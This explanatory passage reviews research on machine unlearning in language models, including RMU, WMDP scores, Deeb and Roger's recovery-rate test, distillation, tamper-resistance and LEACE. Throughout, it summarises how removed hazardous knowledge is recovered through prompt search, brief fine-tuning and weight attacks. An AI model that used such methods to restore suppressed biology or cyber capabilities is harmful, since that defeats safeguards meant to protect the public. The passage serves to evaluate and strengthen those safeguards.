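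The table shows accuracy before and after RMU. MMLU is the broad collection of exam questions. Random guessing scores 25% on all three tests.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

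RMU also removed some knowledge of introductory virology and computer security that Li and colleagues wanted to keep. They did not try it on chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

Two checks seemed to confirm that the knowledge was gone. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the answer from the activations, did only slightly better than chance. The other check, run on just two questions, was an automated search for a prompt that would draw out the answer. It succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but failed on the unlearned model after 2,500.

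There were already reasons to doubt that the weights had lost the knowledge. The formula requires only that one layer's activations change, not that the weights lose information. The biology scores are also suspiciously low. Always picking the longest answer gets 46%, so a model that scores 31% may be failing to process the questions at all.

### How much knowledge remained

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B with full access to its weights. They compared it with two versions they had trained themselves, one with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from the hazardous answers, and one with ordinary refusal training. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on WMDP biology in their setup.

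| Method | Score after the method | Best score recovered without changing weights | Score after training on ten unrelated examples | MMLU after the method (58.1% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 61.6% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 50.7% | 57.0% | 49.7% |

The third column is the strongest evidence. If a model answers correctly without any change to its weights, the weights must already have contained the answers, and the RMU model's weights still contained everything the original model could answer. NPO prevented more of this recovery, but it lowered the general knowledge score by six points. Further training on 1,000 unrelated examples fully restored the score on the removed knowledge under all three methods.

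A failed probe is also weak evidence that knowledge has been removed. When Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers directly from the RMU model's internal layers, they got only 31.8% right, but the same model could be made to score 64.7%.

However, the prompts that raised the RMU model's test score the most did not necessarily restore its ability to hold a conversation. Some prompts did make it conversational again, but its responses to WMDP questions were often wrong and overconfident. The cybersecurity results were too volatile to conclude much from, because the original model had scored only 44%.

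### Separating hidden facts from newly taught ones

If someone trains an unlearned model on virology papers and it then answers virology questions, the training may have recovered knowledge that was still in the weights or taught it again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes an experiment that can distinguish these cases.

Under one strict definition of removal, a model's weights must carry no information about the removed fact. For example, the question might be whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, which is correct, or 1949. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had said so, the weights after unlearning should show no predictable difference. Formally, if Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) must be zero. This is much like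 the strictest case of Pufferfish, with "1948" and "1949" as the pair of secrets.

Nobody can directly measure how much of the removed knowledge remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it using facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the exact years of unrelated historical events. They apply the unlearning method to all the facts, then split them at random into a training group and a test group. They train the unlearned model on the training group and test it on the other. The training can make the model more likely or better able to use any remaining knowledge of the test facts. But since the training group contains no information about those facts, correct answers must come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

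Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, including RMU. The facts came from a list of twentieth-century events, from MMLU, and from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each model trained on 628 facts and answered questions about 157 others. The measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after this training / accuracy of the original model after the same training.

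Among versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material, the recovery rate for knowledge from the model's original training was at least 88% with every method. This rate somewhat overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, or about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

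Deeb and Roger also checked that their test does not give the model new knowledge. They invented random birthdays for random names, trained a model on some of them, and tested it on others it had never been taught. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above chance.

When the researchers first taught a model all the birthdays and then applied unlearning methods, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, about what guessing would give. Removal therefore seemed to work on facts the model had recently learned from one small dataset, but not on facts from its original training. The researchers suspect that late training makes only superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but the result suggests that benchmarks that teach a model fictional facts and then test their removal may overstate how well a method removes facts learned in original training.

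A low recovery rate would not prove removal either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some might not uncover the rest. The test also needs facts independent of one another, so Deeb and Roger say it can't measure whether a model has lost an ability such as coding. The same problem would arise with the skill of working out why an experiment failed.

### Newer methods

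Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found that unlearned knowledge can also be recovered in image classifiers. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten images was around 50%. Further training on only the retained images raised it to nearly 100%. A model retrained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50% after the same further training, so learning from the retained images does not explain the recovery.

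Siddiqui and colleagues could predict whether an unlearned model would resist recovery by measuring how far its weights had moved from the original ones, and they designed methods that move them further. But a large distance doesn't guarantee resistance. Reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, moves the weights a long way without changing what the network computes, and the reordered model would recover the knowledge just as quickly. In 2026 Siddiqui and three of the same co-authors published a position paper arguing that controlling capabilities should be a separate goal from alignment. Triantafillou and colleagues cite that paper on the inherent limits of removing knowledge after training.

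A more drastic approach is to abandon the old weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes suppressing a subject in a trained model, then training a new model from random weights to imitate the suppressed one. Knowledge that remains in the old model's weights but no longer affects its outputs does not pass to the new model. The experiments removed Korean from small language models and certain operations from models trained on arithmetic. They then compared how quickly the suppressed model, the new model and a model trained on filtered data relearned the subject. The new model relearned it more slowly than the suppressed model did.

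The new model took as many training steps as the original had, so distillation saved no compute over retraining in these experiments. Unlike filtering, though, it does not require finding every hazardous document. The new model can process a document that a filter would have missed, because it learns to copy the suppressed model's predictions and not the document itself. If the suppressed model still predicts some hazardous text well, the new model will learn to do so too.

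Other methods try to make relearning slow. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly blends a model's weights with random ones, so that the model starts to resemble an untrained network. Blending completely would erase the whole model, so the developer has to stop partway. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a similar tradeoff between preventing recovery and keeping other knowledge. With its protective setting at 0.0001, the unlearned model was highly vulnerable to recovery. Raising the setting to 0.001 or 0.01 reduced this, but at 0.01 the model began to lose other facts it should have kept, and at 1.0 it lost even those the method had trained it to retain.

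Some methods alter only the prompt, activations or output of a running model. They preserve its general ability, but *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, notes that they may leave the underlying knowledge intact. Like filters, they offer no protection once someone has the weights.

### Recovery cost as a guarantee

Since so many methods leave some knowledge behind, a developer might guarantee only that the knowledge is hard to restore. Let C(M) be the least effort, in data, computing and skill, needed to bring model M up to a chosen score on the hazardous subject. A large C(M) means little by itself, because any model may be slow to learn the subject. Deeb and Roger raise this objection to earlier studies of relearning time, since without a baseline nobody can tell whether a given number of training steps recovered knowledge still in the weights or taught it anew.

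A natural baseline is M₀, a model of the same size and general ability that never saw the subject. The ratio C(M)/C(M₀) is close to 1 if the unlearned model M has no advantage over M₀ in learning the subject, and close to 0 if unlearning only hid the knowledge.

In an example with invented numbers, two evaluators measure how many tokens of further training a model needs to reach 60% on a test, and the second evaluator has a better method.

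| Model | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model (baseline) | 200 million | 100 million |
| Unlearned model A | 50 million (25% of baseline) | 0.5 million (0.5%) |
| Unlearned model B | 240 million (120%) | 90 million (90%) |

The first evaluation suggests that model A lost a fair amount of its knowledge, but the second shows that nearly all of it was still there. In the first evaluation, model B appears harder to train on the subject than a model that had never learned it, perhaps because its developer had hardened it against that evaluator's training method. Model B still looks resistant after the second evaluation, but a third evaluator might find an easier way to teach it the subject.

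Each measurement of effort reflects the best method anyone has tried, so it is an upper bound on the effort required. The measured ratio is less reliable because it divides one upper bound by another, and could therefore be too high or too low.

Such figures can fall quickly. The prompt search that failed against the unlearned Yi-34B after 2,500 steps was reported in March 2024. By the autumn, a modified version of the search had raised the RMU Zephyr model's biology score from 29.9% to 53.9%. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR and claimed that its safeguards survive thousands of steps of further training. Łucki and colleagues say that TAR stops some kinds of further training but has no effect on others. Deeb and Roger tested another defence against further training and, after a wider search over settings, reached the same accuracy as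 with the undefended model. The figure of 10,000 steps for the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* is an upper bound too, but there is reason to expect the true number to be high, because those models had never learned most of the material.

Guaranteeing that removed knowledge is hard to recover requires a lower bound on the computation needed, and that bound has to hold even for methods nobody has invented yet. Computer scientists can rarely prove that a calculation has no shortcut. Cryptographers instead design codes that are secure as long as a well-studied problem is hard, but nobody has shown that finding knowledge in a network's weights is equivalent to such a problem.

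Information theory does set a minimum on the data an attacker needs. If the weights contain no information about a set of facts, no amount of computing will extract them, and the attacker has to get them from elsewhere. But this minimum is very small. A thousand facts, each with four equally likely answers, contain 2,000 bits in total. That is 250 bytes, or about 40 words of plain text.

Indistinguishability gives a bound relative to the baseline. Fix any attacker and any budget, and let S be the set of models from which that attacker could recover the subject within the budget. If the unlearned model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from one retrained without the full concept set, then

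Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model ∈ S] + δ.

If the attacker would succeed against 5% of retrained models, then at ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, they would succeed against at most 5.5% of unlearned ones. This bound applies to every attack, including future ones, because the definition covers every set of models. But the guarantee requires the full concept set, and for large neural networks nobody knows how to certify it without retraining. It also doesn't establish how much effort the attacker would need to recover the knowledge from the retrained model. That effort can still be small if ordinary science teaches most of the subject.

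### What linear erasure proves

One kind of removal does come with a proof that holds for a whole class of attackers. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, removes a labelled concept from a model's activations. Let X be the activations for a piece of text and let Z be a label, such as 1 if the text is about viruses and 0 if it is not. LEACE finds the edit f that solves

minimise E‖f(X) − X‖² subject to Cov(f(X), Z) = 0,

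where f may shift, stretch and rotate the activations but not bend them, as *MidSteer* (2026) sets out. The solution is a formula, so it needs no training. For a yes-or-no concept it removes at most one direction from suitably rescaled activations, which is why it does so little damage.

By the theorem, when this covariance is zero, no linear classifier can predict Z from the edited activations with a lower expected loss than the best classifier that always gives the same output. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual ones for training classifiers. If a fraction p of texts have Z = 1, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average activations of texts with Z = 1 and those with Z = 0, so zero covariance means that the two averages are equal. A linear classifier's average score is then the same for both groups. Because the loss is convex, replacing every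 score in a group with the group's average can't increase the expected loss, and it gives every text the same score.

This argument does not extend to nonlinear classifiers. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and Z is 1 exactly when they match. The average activation is (0, 0) whether or not the numbers match, so the covariance is already zero and LEACE changes nothing. But their product is 1 when they match and −1 when they don't, so it determines Z. A small neural network can learn this rule, and the layers after the edit in a language model are also nonlinear.

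Even against linear classifiers, the theorem covers expected loss, not every measure of success. In the same example, a straight line can classify three of the four combinations correctly, for 75% accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about tests that measure how well a score ranks pairs of examples. Some other erasure methods aim to make the activations fully independent of the label, which would defeat nonlinear classifiers as well.

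Erasing a label may also leave knowledge of the subject in place, so a model that can no longer identify texts about viruses may still contain a great deal of information about viruses. To erase that knowledge, a developer would need a label for every fact, and the erasure would have to survive further training by someone who holds the weights. Triantafillou and colleagues add that erasure can succeed against a chosen class of predictors even if the model doesn't match one retrained without the subject. RMU shows the practical risk, since linear probes found almost nothing in models that still contained the answers.

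### How to settle the question

Researchers could compare three models with the same design: the original, the unlearned version, and one trained from scratch on filtered data. They would agree in advance on several budgets of data, computing and expert time, and plot each model's score on the subject against the budget. If the unlearned model's curve followed the filtered model's, that would be good evidence that the knowledge was gone, whereas a rise almost as soon as further training began would mean it had only been hidden.

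The people who try to recover the knowledge should not be the people who designed the removal method, and they should keep their techniques private until the developer has finished changing the model. TamperBench offers a shared collection of attacks, defences and scoring rules, which would make results comparable. But a developer can tune a method to pass any published test, as may have happened with the invented model B.

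Evaluators may not need many held-out tests. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), by Che, Casper and colleagues, tested unlearning and safety training against a range of attacks on prompts, activations and weights. A model's resistance to one attack correlated with its resistance to others, so a few underlying dimensions captured most of the variation. The success of some attacks on the weights also correlated with the success of held-out prompt attacks. Evaluators could therefore use these weight attacks to estimate a model's resistance to prompts they have not thought of, although the correlation might not hold for a defence built to beat those particular attacks.

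The evaluators would also need facts that are independent of one another, as in Deeb and Roger's experiment, so that training at the larger budgets doesn't simply teach the answers. Skills can't be divided this way, so the filtered model would be the only control, and its improvement from the same training would measure how much the training taught. This comparison is expensive because someone has to train the filtered model, and a developer who has done that could release it instead of the unlearned one. It makes more sense to test an unlearning method this way once, on a moderately sized model, before developers rely on the method for models too expensive to train twice.
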